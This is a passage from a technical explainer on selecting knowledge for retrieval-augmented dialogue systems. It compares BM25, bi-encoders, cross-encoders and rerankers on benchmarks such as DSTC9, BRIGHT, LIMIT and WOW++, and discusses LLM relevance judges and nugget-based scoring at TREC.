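A neural model is not automatically better than counting words. The untrained encoder was right only a quarter as often as TF-IDF, although it uses the same kind of language model as the winning selector. It may not even have beaten chance. A restaurant had about five entries on average and the largest group, general questions about hotels, had 24, so a random pick would be right between 4% and 20% of the time. BERT's general training consists largely of predicting missing words, and nothing in it makes a question's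 vector similar to its answer's.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from training alone, because the winning selector also reads the conversation and the entry together, while the untrained one encodes them separately. The experiment didn't include a trained bi-encoder. The lexical scores might have been higher with a shorter query, since Katsis and colleagues found that including earlier turns made BM25 worse. Recall@5 is also a lenient measure for every selector when a restaurant has only five entries.

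### A new city and new subjects

A competition at the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9) tested whether this kind of selector works on unfamiliar material. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2021) describe the competition in a second paper called *Beyond Domain APIs*. Teams trained their systems on the Cambridge conversations, but about half of the test questions came from new conversations about San Francisco, some of them spoken. The San Francisco data added 9,139 FAQ entries and a new subject, tourist attractions.

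The organisers' baseline was a cross-encoder built on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained with negatives drawn at random from the whole FAQ collection. Its recall@1 was 62.0%. The best of the 24 teams combined several models and reached 92.4%. These scores also count a question as missed if the system failed to detect that the question required the FAQ pages.

The organisers report human ratings of the finished replies for the unseen material. The baseline scored substantially lower on San Francisco than on Cambridge, while the top two teams scored slightly higher on San Francisco. Training on one city can therefore carry over to another, although these ratings also depend on the generator.

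Chaudhary, Dzodzo and colleagues (2021), in *Unstructured Knowledge Access in Task-oriented Dialog Modeling*, describe a system that first identifies the service and the hotel, restaurant or attraction, and then uses BERT to choose the FAQ entry. When they specified which questions needed the FAQ, the system's recall@1 was 96.4% on the Cambridge validation set and 86.7% on the test set. They attribute the drop to entries that the model had not seen in training.

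Once the system had identified the right place, however, it chose the right entry about as often for the new subject, attractions (94.7%), as for hotels (94.1%) and restaurants (96.0%). It did much worse on trains (81.8%) and taxis (75.4%), which were both in the training data, so the new subject was not the main problem. Many of the errors involved entries that resembled each other. One user asked, "Will I have to pay extra to tip the driver in this area?" The system ranked an entry on accepted types of payment first and the entry that mentions tipping third. Chaudhary and colleagues found 19 similar errors about taxi payments. A trained model can make much the same mistake as TF-IDF, matching "pay" with "payments" and giving too little weight to "tip".

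### Choosing with all the candidates in view

A cross-encoder scores each item separately, so it can't use one item to interpret another. *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues* (Sun, Ren and Ren, 2023) gives the example of a text fragment that begins "This work led to their". Only the surrounding text shows that "their" refers to the actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil.

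The GenKS system gives every snippet a label such as k5 and puts all the snippets and the conversation into one input. The language model BART then generates the label of the snippet it selects, followed by the reply. The input also marks which snippets earlier turns used, so the model can track how the conversation moves from one fact to the next.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, GenKS picked the same sentence as the human in 34.2% of turns on familiar topics and 36.6% on new ones. The same language model reached 29.8% and 29.7% when it scored each sentence separately. Removing the original order of the sentences eliminated about half of the gain, so the surrounding text helped. These scores are much lower than the 83.4% for FAQ entries, but in open conversation several sentences may suit the same reply.

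GenKS can read only 1,024 tokens, so a smaller model first has to choose one passage. The smaller model chose the right passage for about 76% of turns, and GenKS could not select the right knowledge for the rest.

Current large language models can read much more text. The second reranker in the Apple example, GPT-4.1, compares 20 passages at once. A developer can build a reranker like this without relevance labels by giving the model the query and the passages in a prompt and asking it to order the passages by relevance. Other rerankers are trained specifically for ranking. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes Rank-R1-14B, which writes out its reasoning about the query and the candidate passages before ranking them. It learned to do this from a small set of relevance labels through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good outputs.

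### Older and newer models on varied collections

In 2021, the BEIR benchmark brought together 18 search datasets on subjects from medicine to finance. According to a review, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), the bi-encoders of that time beat lexical search methods such as BM25 on data like their training data, but did worse than BM25 on other data. They had particular trouble with the biomedical questions of BioASQ, whose technical vocabulary was missing from their training data.

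More recent models have changed this result. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested BM25 and two bi-encoders on seven BEIR datasets: a small model based on DistilBERT, from 2020 or earlier, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025. For each query, they retrieved as many documents as were labeled relevant and measured recall. BM25 beat the small model on five of the seven datasets but beat Qwen3 on only one, a collection of arguments on controversial questions. On the dataset of scientific claims, recall was 54% for BM25, 41% for the small model and 63% for Qwen3.

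BM25 is therefore no longer safer than the best general models on a new subject. It may still be safer than a small model, or when the subject has its own vocabulary.

### Queries that need reasoning

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark whose queries usually do not resemble the passages that answer them, unlike most queries in BEIR. It has 1,384 queries in 12 datasets. In seven of these, each query is a post from a StackExchange forum, such as biology or economics, and the relevant passages come from web pages that people linked in accepted or popular answers. Annotators kept only the passages they all agreed were helpful, and added unhelpful passages on the same topic. In the coding and mathematics datasets, a document can be relevant because it uses the same algorithm or theorem as the query, even if its wording is completely different.

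Results on BRIGHT use a measure called nDCG@10. A relevant item at rank r earns 1 / log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 point at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. The measure divides the total by the highest total possible for that query.

On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25 scored 14.5. Embedding models with fewer than a billion parameters scored between 13.7 and 14.9, and the best large one scored 22.5. Models trained for this kind of query have since scored higher. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists ReasonIR-8B at 24.4, ahead of BM25 on all 12 datasets, and a retriever with 4 billion parameters at 28.9.

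BM25 retrieves much better when a language model writes the query. Su and colleagues asked language models to identify the main problem in each post, reason about what a relevant document should contain and draft an answer. They then searched with that text. BM25 gained more than any other retriever, and with text from GPT-4 it scored higher than all the embedding models in the test. A draft answer is likely to contain technical terms that the forum user did not know. Su and colleagues suggest that trained models gained less because these long, machine-written queries were unlike their training data.

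Trained rerankers can also fail on such queries. The table shows the average scores after reranking BM25's results:

| Reranker | Top 10 reranked | Top 100 reranked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| MiniLM, a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO | 13.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

Results got worse as the small cross-encoder reranked more passages. It had been trained on short web searches and probably ranked passages that were merely on topic above ones that would help solve the problem.

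Even a recent reranker can lower retrieval scores. *DecisionRank* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Reranker-8B raised the average on BEIR from 43.7 to 55.6 but reduced it on BRIGHT from 30.6 to 27.2. On BRIGHT, the retriever searched with GPT-4's reasoning but the reranker received only the original query, so some of the loss may come from the poorer query.

### One vector for each item

A bi-encoder has a further limitation, which comes from its geometry. For a collection of n items, a retriever might have to return any set of k items as its top results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that vectors with d entries can produce every such set only if

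C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. All vectors have length 1, and the items in the set must outscore all the others by at least 2γ.

In the proof, every set needs a query vector that ranks its items first. If two sets differ, one contains an item that the other lacks, and the required gap in scores means their query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. A sphere of radius 1 has room for only a limited number of points that far apart, and the limit depends on d.

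With γ = 0.1, embeddings of a million items need at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any possible pair, at least 425 for any set of 100, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and large search engines usually use fewer than 1,000. But answering real questions requires only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so the theorem alone doesn't show that retrieval will fail in practice.

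Weller and colleagues created a dataset called LIMIT to test actual models. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each query asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has two correct documents, and the 1,000 queries cover almost every possible pair from a group of 46 documents. The embedding models mostly failed to reach 20% recall even in the top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect.

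BM25's advantage depended on matching words. In a version with only the 46 documents, the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most of the embedding models, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the documents directly, received all 46 original documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly.

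The number of dimensions probably does not explain these failures. Weller and colleagues themselves found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when they optimized the vectors directly instead of using a language model to produce them. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows theoretically that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

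Wikum and colleagues tested whether the query vectors were the cause. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, tried to compute a vector that would rank the relevant documents first. On LIMIT this worked for every query, even with the small model's document vectors. The models' own query vectors retrieved only 0.2% of the relevant documents for the small model and 1.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. On most of the 20 datasets in the study, a well-placed query vector could have retrieved over 95% of the relevant documents, while the models usually retrieved less than half.

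More training did not fix this. After training on 700 of the LIMIT queries, Qwen3 retrieved every relevant document for those queries but only 6.8% of them for new queries. On BRIGHT, the averages were 98.2% for training queries and 24.5% for new ones. The model had memorised its training queries without learning a general rule for placing new queries. Wikum and colleagues note that a different training method might do better, and most of the BRIGHT datasets had fewer than 100 training queries.

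Storing more than one vector per document helps much more. ColBERT and similar models store a vector for every token. For each token in the query, the system finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities to score the document. After the same training, a model of this type found 99.8% of the relevant documents for new LIMIT queries. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports a similar gap on the 46-document version, measured by the share of relevant documents in the top two results: 19.0% to 54.3% for models with one vector per document, 83.5% for a ColBERT-style model and 91.4% for the paper's own model. Matching token by token preserves some of the precision of lexical search and can still recognise synonyms.

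### Where lexical search still wins

LIMIT shows that the case for BM25 is clearest when a query names one specific detail and the documents are otherwise much alike, as company records and product lists often are. The query must use the same word as the document, though, as the synonym test showed.

BM25 can also outperform general embedding models on long technical questions. On the original BRIGHT queries, Wikum and colleagues found higher recall for BM25 than for Qwen3-Embedding-4B on seven of the 12 datasets. Three of those differences were smaller than one percentage point, but some were large. For questions about Pony, a rare programming language, BM25 found 10.9% of the relevant documents and Qwen3 found 0.4%. Retrievers trained for reasoning queries, such as ReasonIR-8B, remove most of this advantage.

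Lexical search also does well when a capable language model controls it. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave GPT-5.5 a search tool based on BM25 and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. The searches returned 94.7% of the needed evidence, and the system outperformed published search agents with trained retrievers, though its language model may account for much of that lead. Adjusting BM25's constants raised evidence recall by 11.1%, and retrieving more results per search raised it by 25.3%. As with the Greek statutes, the model's ability to search again in new words probably also helped.

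In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, trained embeddings were better than BM25 overall, but BM25 gave better results for 24% of the queries in one dataset and 21% in another. Choosing the better method for each query would have raised nDCG@10 by about 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers tried to predict the better method from the query with several classifiers and two large language models, but none did clearly better than chance. One of the datasets had only 132 queries, so they may have missed a weak pattern. Until someone finds a reliable way to choose, the practical alternative is to run both searches and merge their rankings.

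## Why several valid knowledge items make selection hard to score

In one Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, the apprentice asks whether the wizard knows any famous guitar players or has a favourite. Eric and colleagues list four candidate sentences, about Eric Clapton, Buddy Guy, Doyle Bramhall II and John Mayall, that would each lead to a good reply. The wizard clicked on the sentence about Clapton, which made it the gold item. A selector that picks the sentence about Buddy Guy scores zero for this turn, the same as one that picks an irrelevant sentence.

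Suppose m candidates are equally valid and the annotator picks one at random. A perfect selector always picks a valid item but matches the annotator's choice only 1/m of the time, which is 25% for the four guitarists and 12.5% for m = 8. If the selector returns k of the valid items, the gold item is among them with probability k/m, so even recall@5 would be only 62.5% for m = 8.

The low ceiling also shrinks the differences between selectors. A selector that picks a valid item in 60% of contexts would score 0.6 × 12.5% = 7.5%. In a test of 100 contexts, the perfect selector would match about 12 or 13 gold items and the weaker one 7 or 8, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

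In a real dataset, the number of valid items, m, varies between contexts. The ceiling on selection accuracy is then the average of 1/m, which is higher than 1 divided by the average m. If half the contexts have one valid item and half have 15, the average m is 8, but the ceiling is about 53% rather than 12.5%. Annotators also prefer some valid items to others. If 40% of them would choose Clapton, a selector that always picks Clapton scores 40%. A score above 1/m may therefore mean only that the selector has learned the annotators' preferences, which gives the generator no better evidence.

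### Guessing the gold item with and without the reply

Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from having to guess. They tested how well models and people could find the gold sentence in Wizard of Wikipedia, first from the conversation alone and then with the wizard's reply as well. The human results come from 20 randomly chosen dialogues.

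| Selector | Without the reply | With the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| BERT | 23.4% | 78.2% |
| BERT, given the earlier gold choices | 27.3% | 79.2% |
| Human annotators | 17.1% | 83.7% |

People can usually recognise the source of a reply, but they are poor at predicting which source another person will use. Their 17.1% accuracy at prediction is what a perfect selector would score if about six sentences were equally valid. Even when they could see the reply, people missed the source in 16% of cases, which probably include replies that fit two sentences equally well.

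BERT did better than people without the reply, but it probably did not understand the conversations better. It had trained on wizards' choices in thousands of other dialogues, so it had probably learned what wizards tend to click on. The human sample is also small, so the six-point difference may not be reliable.

Kim, Ahn and Kim then built a selector, the sequential knowledge transformer, that uses the reply during training. It treats the chosen sentence as a latent variable, which means that the model has to infer it. For each turn, the model computes two probability distributions over the candidates:

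- the prior π(k), based on the conversation so far and the sentences it inferred for earlier turns;
- the posterior q(k), based on the same information plus the wizard's reply.

During training, the model draws a sentence k_s from the posterior, and the generator learns to write the wizard's reply from it. The loss for one turn is

L = −ln p(y | x, k_s) + KL(q ‖ π) − λ ln q(k_a)

where x is the conversation, y is the reply and k_a is the gold sentence. The first term is small when the sampled sentence makes the reply probable. The last term trains the posterior to favour the gold sentence, with a weight λ that the developer sets. The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(k) ln(q(k) / π(k)), which measures how far the prior is from the posterior. Reducing it teaches the prior to anticipate, without the reply, what the posterior can infer from it. At run time the current reply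 does not exist yet, so the system picks the sentence with the highest prior probability.

Suppose that, given the reply, the posterior assigns 0.85 to Clapton and 0.05 to each of the other three guitarists. If the prior assigns 0.25 to each guitarist, the divergence is about 0.80. If it assigns 0.01 to Clapton and 0.33 to each of the others, the divergence is about 3.49. A prior spread evenly over the valid items therefore adds much less to the loss than one that nearly rules out the item the wizard used.

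The selector matched the gold sentence in 26.8% of turns on familiar topics and 18.3% on new ones. The strongest comparison model, which also used the posterior but did not track earlier selections, reached 25.5% and 14.4%. The replies improved only slightly. Their word overlap with the human reply (unigram F1) rose from 19.0 to 19.3 on familiar topics and from 15.6 to 16.1 on new ones. The model still needed gold labels. PostKS, an earlier model that learned only from the replies, reached 4.8% on familiar topics, and adding a loss term for the gold labels raised this to 23.4%.

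This training method allows for several valid items, but the test still counts only one as correct, so the higher accuracy could come from choosing better evidence or from predicting the wizards' habits more closely.

### Gold labels that follow the page

One of those habits is using an article's sentences in order. Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the Knowledge*, tested a rule that ignores what anyone says in the conversation. It starts with the first sentence of the article on the topic, then picks the sentence after the one the wizard last used. The rule matched the gold label in 28.3% of turns on familiar topics and 30.2% on new ones, more than the sequential knowledge transformer on both. A RoBERTa-based classifier reached 28.6% and 26.6%.

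In the training data, 91% of wizards used the topic's own article in their first turn. About 65% started with the first sentence of whichever passage they used, whereas picking a sentence at random from the topic's article would select the first one about 10% of the time.

Reading on through an article can be a sensible way to hold a conversation, so this alone does not make the labels bad. That explanation fits Topical-Chat less well, because its workers saw groups of facts about three subjects, numbered in an order unrelated to the accompanying news article. Lotfi and colleagues found that workers still tended to move from the first group to the second and third as the conversation went on, so some of the labels probably reflect the layout of the screen.

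This gives a second possible reason why GenKS lost about half its gain without the original sentence order. It may no longer have been able to identify which sentence came next on the page.

### Ten opinions for each context

Eric and colleagues tried to replace the single gold label with a count of how many people accept each sentence. In a pilot study, 40 annotators read 20 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues, each with about 30 candidate sentences, and marked every sentence that could help with a relevant next reply without changing the subject. Of the 610 candidates, seven were marked by all 40 annotators and 177 by none. On average, 77% of annotators marked a given gold sentence, but only one of the 20 gold sentences was marked by all 40.

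The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that give the same verdict on a sentence, averaged over all sentences. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often annotators say yes and no overall. Kappa was 0.477 for all 610 sentences and 0.06 for the 20 gold ones.

The second figure, a kappa of 0.06, is compatible with most annotators accepting the gold sentences, because kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. When people say yes 77% of the time, chance agreement is already 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65, so a kappa of 0.06 means that actual agreement was about 0.67. If exactly 77% of annotators had accepted each gold sentence, kappa would be close to zero, even though every sentence had a large majority behind it. Kappa would reach 1 only if everyone accepted the same 15 or so sentences and rejected the same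 five.

A kappa of 0.06 therefore shows that the annotators rarely agreed on which gold sentences to reject, not that the gold sentences were poor. Kappa was higher for the full set because that set includes many sentences that almost everyone recognized as irrelevant.

Eric and colleagues also checked whether a few careless annotators had caused the disagreement. Across 100 random groups of ten annotators, kappa ranged only from 0.40 to 0.59. They concluded that relevance in open conversation is partly a matter of opinion and that a dataset should record the share of people who accept each item.

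The resulting dataset, WOW++, covers one turn from each of 798 dialogues. Ten crowdworkers judged about 30 candidates for each turn, and a candidate counts as relevant if its share of the votes reaches 0.6.

| Relevant candidates | Contexts |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| One | 41 |
| More than one | 718 |

Each context has eight relevant items on average, which gives the 12.5% in the calculation above. This average depends heavily on the threshold. The researchers, who also inspected a sample of the results, set the cut-off at the third quartile of all the votes, so about a quarter of the 30 candidates, or 7.5, were bound to pass. But the conversations were often open-ended. In a sample the researchers sorted by type, 57% of the users' last turns were general statements, such as "Soap operas seem so bad to me", and another 10% were personal questions.

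The original gold sentence was among the candidates in 697 contexts. In 160 of these (23%), it fell below the threshold, and in 136 of those, at least one other sentence passed. In one case, the user says they have had their heart broken a few times and asks about the other speaker. The gold sentence describes two television characters' Valentine's plans, while the alternatives explain the idea of a broken heart.

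A selector that always agreed with the majority of annotators would miss the gold label in all 160 contexts. Some of these labels may still be valid, because up to half the annotators may have accepted the gold sentence, and one person wrote a reply from it. Others were plainly poor, and Eric and colleagues attribute most of these to noise in the original dataset.

### How the new labels change the comparison

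With these votes, it is possible to ask how often a selector's first choice is acceptable, whichever sentence the wizard used. The reciprocal rank at 1 gives this share directly, because it is 1 if the top item is relevant and 0 if not. Eric and colleagues compared TF-IDF with RoBERTa cross-encoders that differed only in their training data:

| Selector | New topics | Familiar topics |
|---|---|---|
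| TF-IDF | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, all the original gold labels | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa, gold labels for 400 contexts | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, WOW++ labels for the same 400 contexts | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa, original and WOW++ labels | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Scoring against a single gold label greatly understates how well the selectors perform. TF-IDF ranks an acceptable sentence first in about two-thirds of contexts on new topics. But an acceptable sentence is also easy to pick by luck. With eight relevant sentences out of 30, a random pick would succeed about 27% of the time.

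The cross-encoder trained on gold labels for 400 contexts barely beat that on new topics. With only one sentence per context marked as relevant, it often learned to reject valid ones. The WOW++ version, trained on the same conversations and about the same number of examples, also beat the model trained on all the original labels, which had roughly ten times as many examples. Adding the original labels to the WOW++ labels made the results worse.

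The comparison somewhat favours the WOW++ model, because its training and test labels came from the same kind of annotators, using the same instructions and threshold. On new topics, it leads TF-IDF by nine points, or about 18 of the 200 test contexts. The trained cross-encoder had a much larger lead, 32 points, on hotel and travel FAQ entries, where usually only one entry was right. Even simple word overlap often finds an acceptable sentence when there are many.

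The researchers then passed the top sentence to a generator based on GPT-2 and asked people which reply they preferred.

| Selector | Judged more appropriate | Judged more informative |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 21.5% | 22% |
| RoBERTa trained on WOW++ | 49.5% | 47.5% |

The remaining judgments, 29% for appropriateness and 30.5% for informativeness, favoured neither reply. One reason for the clear preference is that TF-IDF often selected a sentence that repeated the conversation, as in the Nickelback example.

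In another test, two expert annotators rated replies for 100 contexts on a scale from 0 to 2. On new topics, replies based on the crowd's favourite sentence scored 1.25 for informativeness, compared with 1.00 for replies based on the original gold sentence. Appropriateness scores were nearly the same, at 1.34 and 1.33. Better selection made the replies more useful, but neither test measured unsupported content, so the results don't show whether it reduced hallucination.

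### Several reference replies

Another remedy is to collect more than one human reply per context. Holl-E, a dataset of conversations about films, does this for its test set. Moghe, Arora and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems*, gave workers the plot, reviews, comments and a table of facts for each film. One worker played both speakers, and the second speaker's lines had to copy or adapt text from these sources. For the test set, workers wrote up to three more replies to each context, and 78% of the test cases have several replies.

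In a chat about *The Secret Life of Pets*, one speaker says that the film delivered what it promised. The replies all fit, though they have almost nothing in common. They express surprise at the film's low ratings, praise a character called Gidget, mention owning a Great Dane, and call the story predictable but funny.

Kim, Ahn and Kim converted Holl-E's source passages into gold sentences and tested seven models twice, the second time counting a selection as correct if it matched any of the references. Their own model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 39.2%, and a BERT baseline's rose from 28.2% to 37.5%. Only two neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking, and they were less than half a percentage point apart in both tests.

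A single label may thus be good enough for ranking similar models, even when it greatly understates how often they choose well. Even the extra references leave out many valid items. The score for random selection rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, which suggests about two gold sentences per context. If eight sentences are valid and the dataset records two, a selector that always picks a valid sentence, with no preference among the eight, would score only 25% on average.

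### Relevance judgments written by models

People can't read every candidate in a collection of millions of passages, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge relevance. TREC has tested this in its retrieval-augmented generation track. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes the tool used in much of this work, an open-source version of a relevance assessor from Microsoft's Bing. It asks a language model to grade how relevant each passage is to a query.

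NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, combined human and model judgments in several ways for the 2024 track, as listed on its *2024 RAG Search Track* page. People judged some passages without help. In other conditions, a model first removed passages it graded irrelevant, and in some of these the assessor also saw the model's grade. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared the results for 77 submissions from 19 teams. Rankings based on fully automatic grades correlated highly with those based on human grades, though the human assessors were stricter than the model.

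The 2025 track used longer requests, called narratives, that ask about several things at once. One asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset are changing it. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how the organisers split each narrative into simpler sub-narratives. A passage then received a grade:

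- 0 if it had nothing to do with the narrative;
- 1 if it was on the subject but answered no sub-narrative;
- 2 if it answered one sub-narrative;
- 3 if it answered two or three;
- 4 if it answered four or more.

Graded labels solve part of the guitarist problem because any number of passages can get the same grade. Human assessors graded passages for 22 narratives, and a group of language models graded them separately. The table gives nDCG@30 for some of the 46 submissions. SPLADE-v3 is a model that learns how much weight to give each word.

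| Retriever | Human grades | Model grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Arctic-Embed-L, a bi-encoder | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Best submission | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Trained selection beats BM25 by a large margin here under both sets of grades, so single gold labels alone do not explain its lead.

Agreement on single passages was much weaker. The track invited teams to submit their own automatic grades, and the submission that agreed best with the human assessors gave the same grade to only 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. Another submission matched 32% of the grades but had a kappa of 0.00, so its agreement was no better than chance.

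Rankings can still be correct despite such errors because they average over many passages. Suppose a judge accepts all relevant passages and also a fifth of the irrelevant ones. A system whose results are 50% relevant would score 60%, and one at 70% would score 76%. Both scores are too high, but the order is right. The order is reliable only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors for every system. Averages also don't show whether a particular passage supports an answer.

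Some disagreements also come from human error. *UMBRELA* examines passages from an earlier TREC test that people had given the top grade and the model had graded 0, and considers the human grade unjustified in some cases.

Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-Judge* how a judge's errors can favour particular systems. A language model may prefer text that it or a similar model wrote. A system may choose its evidence in much the same way as the judge grades it, as when the same model reranks the passages and then assesses them. The judge may also have seen the test data in training.

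The TREC Auto-Judge benchmark compares automatic judges with human assessments across several tasks. It collects the judges' output before the human labels become public, so the models can't have trained on those labels. In the 2026 round, the deadline for judges of submissions to two TREC tracks was 30 September, and the human assessments for checking them were due after the TREC conference.

### Scoring facts instead of passages

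The TREC track also scores the finished answers by the facts they contain, which the organisers call nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which uses language models both to extract nuggets from relevant passages and to check which of them appear in an answer. Each nugget is either vital or merely useful. Strict vital recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains.

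Upadhyay and colleagues give five nuggets for the narrative about sport, with the results for one answer:

| Nugget | Vital? | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is unequal and controversial | Yes | Fully |
| The Olympics and World Cup foster national pride | Yes | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Yes | Partly |
| Sport strengthens communities | No | Fully |
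| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | No | No |

Strict vital recall for these five is 1/3, because the answer fully contains only one of the three vital nuggets. The fact about pay can come from any passage that contains it, so no passage has to be labeled as gold.

Automatic scoring again works better for rankings than for exact values. In the 2024 track, fully automatic scores agreed strongly with human-based ones for whole submissions, and agreement was stronger when models did only one of the two steps. In 2025, the best submission had a strict vital recall of 0.39 when people checked the answers. When GPT-4.1 checked them against the same nuggets, that submission scored 0.48, behind another submission's 0.50.

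A high score for facts does not mean that an answer is well supported. The track checked support separately by comparing each sentence with the first passage it cited. That best submission had a support score of only 0.36. The submission with the highest support score, 0.84, had a strict vital recall of 0.06, the lowest among the answers that people checked for nuggets. Some low support scores may come from poor citations, since the right passage could have been cited second. Even so, researchers need both measures to distinguish a thorough answer from a grounded one.

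Nugget recall also works badly for the guitarist question. If the nugget list included a fact about each of the four musicians, a natural reply that mentions only Clapton would score 25%. Nugget recall suits requests that need several facts. To score this reply fairly, it would have to treat the four guitarists as alternatives.

### Scoring an item by its effect on the answer

Another approach is to ignore relevance labels and ask whether an item helps the generator. Huang, He and colleagues (2021), in *PLATO-KAG*, train a selector this way. The selector picks eight items, and the generator computes how probable the human reply would be with each of them. Training increases

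Σ p(z | c) × p(r | c, z)^(1/T)

where c is the context, z is one of the eight items, r is the human reply and T is its length in tokens. The exponent 1/T turns the probability of the whole reply into an average per token. Without it, the long product of token probabilities in the reply would count far more than the single probability of the selection.

In one conversation about the fitness programme Zumba, the human reply names a Brazilian pop singer who was its ambassador. Suppose the selector gives a probability of 0.3 to a sentence about the ambassador and 0.7 to one about dance styles. If the reply's average token probability is 0.5 with the ambassador sentence and 0.2 with the dance sentence, they contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the sum. The ambassador sentence's share is 0.15 / 0.29 ≈ 0.52, so training raises its probability from 0.3 towards 0.52.

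On Wizard of Wikipedia, this selector found the gold sentence in 25.3% of turns on both familiar and new topics, though it was trained without gold labels. A comparison model trained with them reached 26.5% on familiar topics and 26.0% on new ones. But the method still depends on a single human reply. In the test, PLATO-KAG answered the Zumba question by listing dance styles, which was a good reply. If the same conversation were in the training data, the sentence about dance styles would lose probability only because one person had chosen to mention the singer.

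For a factual question, a developer could avoid this by checking whether the answer is correct, however the generator words it. But if the generator can already answer correctly from its training, the right passage has no effect on the answer and appears useless.

The effect of a passage also depends on the other passages selected. Let v(S) be 1 if the generator answers correctly with the set S and 0 otherwise, and suppose it fails without any passage. If passages a and b both state the needed fact, then v({a}) = v({b}) = v({a, b}) = 1. Removing either one from the pair changes nothing, so a test that removes one passage at a time would give both a value of zero. If the answer needs one fact from each passage, then v({a}) = v({b}) = 0 and v({a, b}) = 1, so a test that tries each passage alone would give both a value of zero. Because both tests can miss useful passages, a reliable test has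 to score the whole selected set.

### One item is enough, or all of them are needed

Recall has the same weakness. Suppose a dataset marks four items as relevant and the selector returns two of them. Recall is 50% regardless of how many items the answer needs. This selection fully succeeds for the guitarist question, where one musician is enough, but fails for a question whose answer depends on all four items.

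A system that answers questions from customer reviews needs a whole set of knowledge items. In data from the eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, users ask questions such as whether a hotel's Wi-Fi is good enough for watching videos, and the evidence is in reviews and FAQ entries. *Task Oriented Conversational Modelling With Subjective Knowledge* (Kumar, 2023) reports an F1 between 0.82 and 0.83 for selection on this task, but the selector found exactly the right set in only 36% to 40% of cases. F1 combines precision and recall and gives credit for partly correct sets.

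Suppose five reviews mention the Wi-Fi, four positive and one negative, and the selector returns all but one of them. Precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is a high 0.89 or so, whichever one is missing. If the negative review is missing, the generator may write that all the guests were satisfied, which is wrong even though every selected review supports it. Omitting one of the positive reviews would do no harm.

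Many requests combine both situations. The narrative about sport has nine sub-narratives, and an answer should cover all of them, but many different passages would do for each one. A suitable measure counts the sub-narratives that at least one selected passage answers. Suppose five passages each earn a grade of 3, but all answer the same two sub-narratives, on pay and business. The generator would then have no evidence for the other seven. Five passages with a grade of 2, each answering a different sub-narrative, would cover five.

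## What the generator writes when the needed fact is missing

Suppose a user asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the selector misses every passage with the answer. Instead, it returns a sentence giving the birth date of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln, as 1 August 1843. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence as an example of a passage that is related to a question but does not answer it. The generator then has to respond without evidence for Abraham Lincoln's birth date.

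### Five outcomes

The table gives an invented reply for each outcome.

| Outcome | Reply | Right answer? | Unsupported content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | "The passage does not give his date of birth." | No answer | No |
| Answering correctly from memory | "12 February 1809." | Yes | Yes |
| Inventing | "3 March 1811." | No | Yes |
| Faithfully repeating a distractor | "His eldest son, Robert, was born on 1 August 1843." | No | No |
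| Mixing memory with a distractor | "1 August 1809." | No | Yes |

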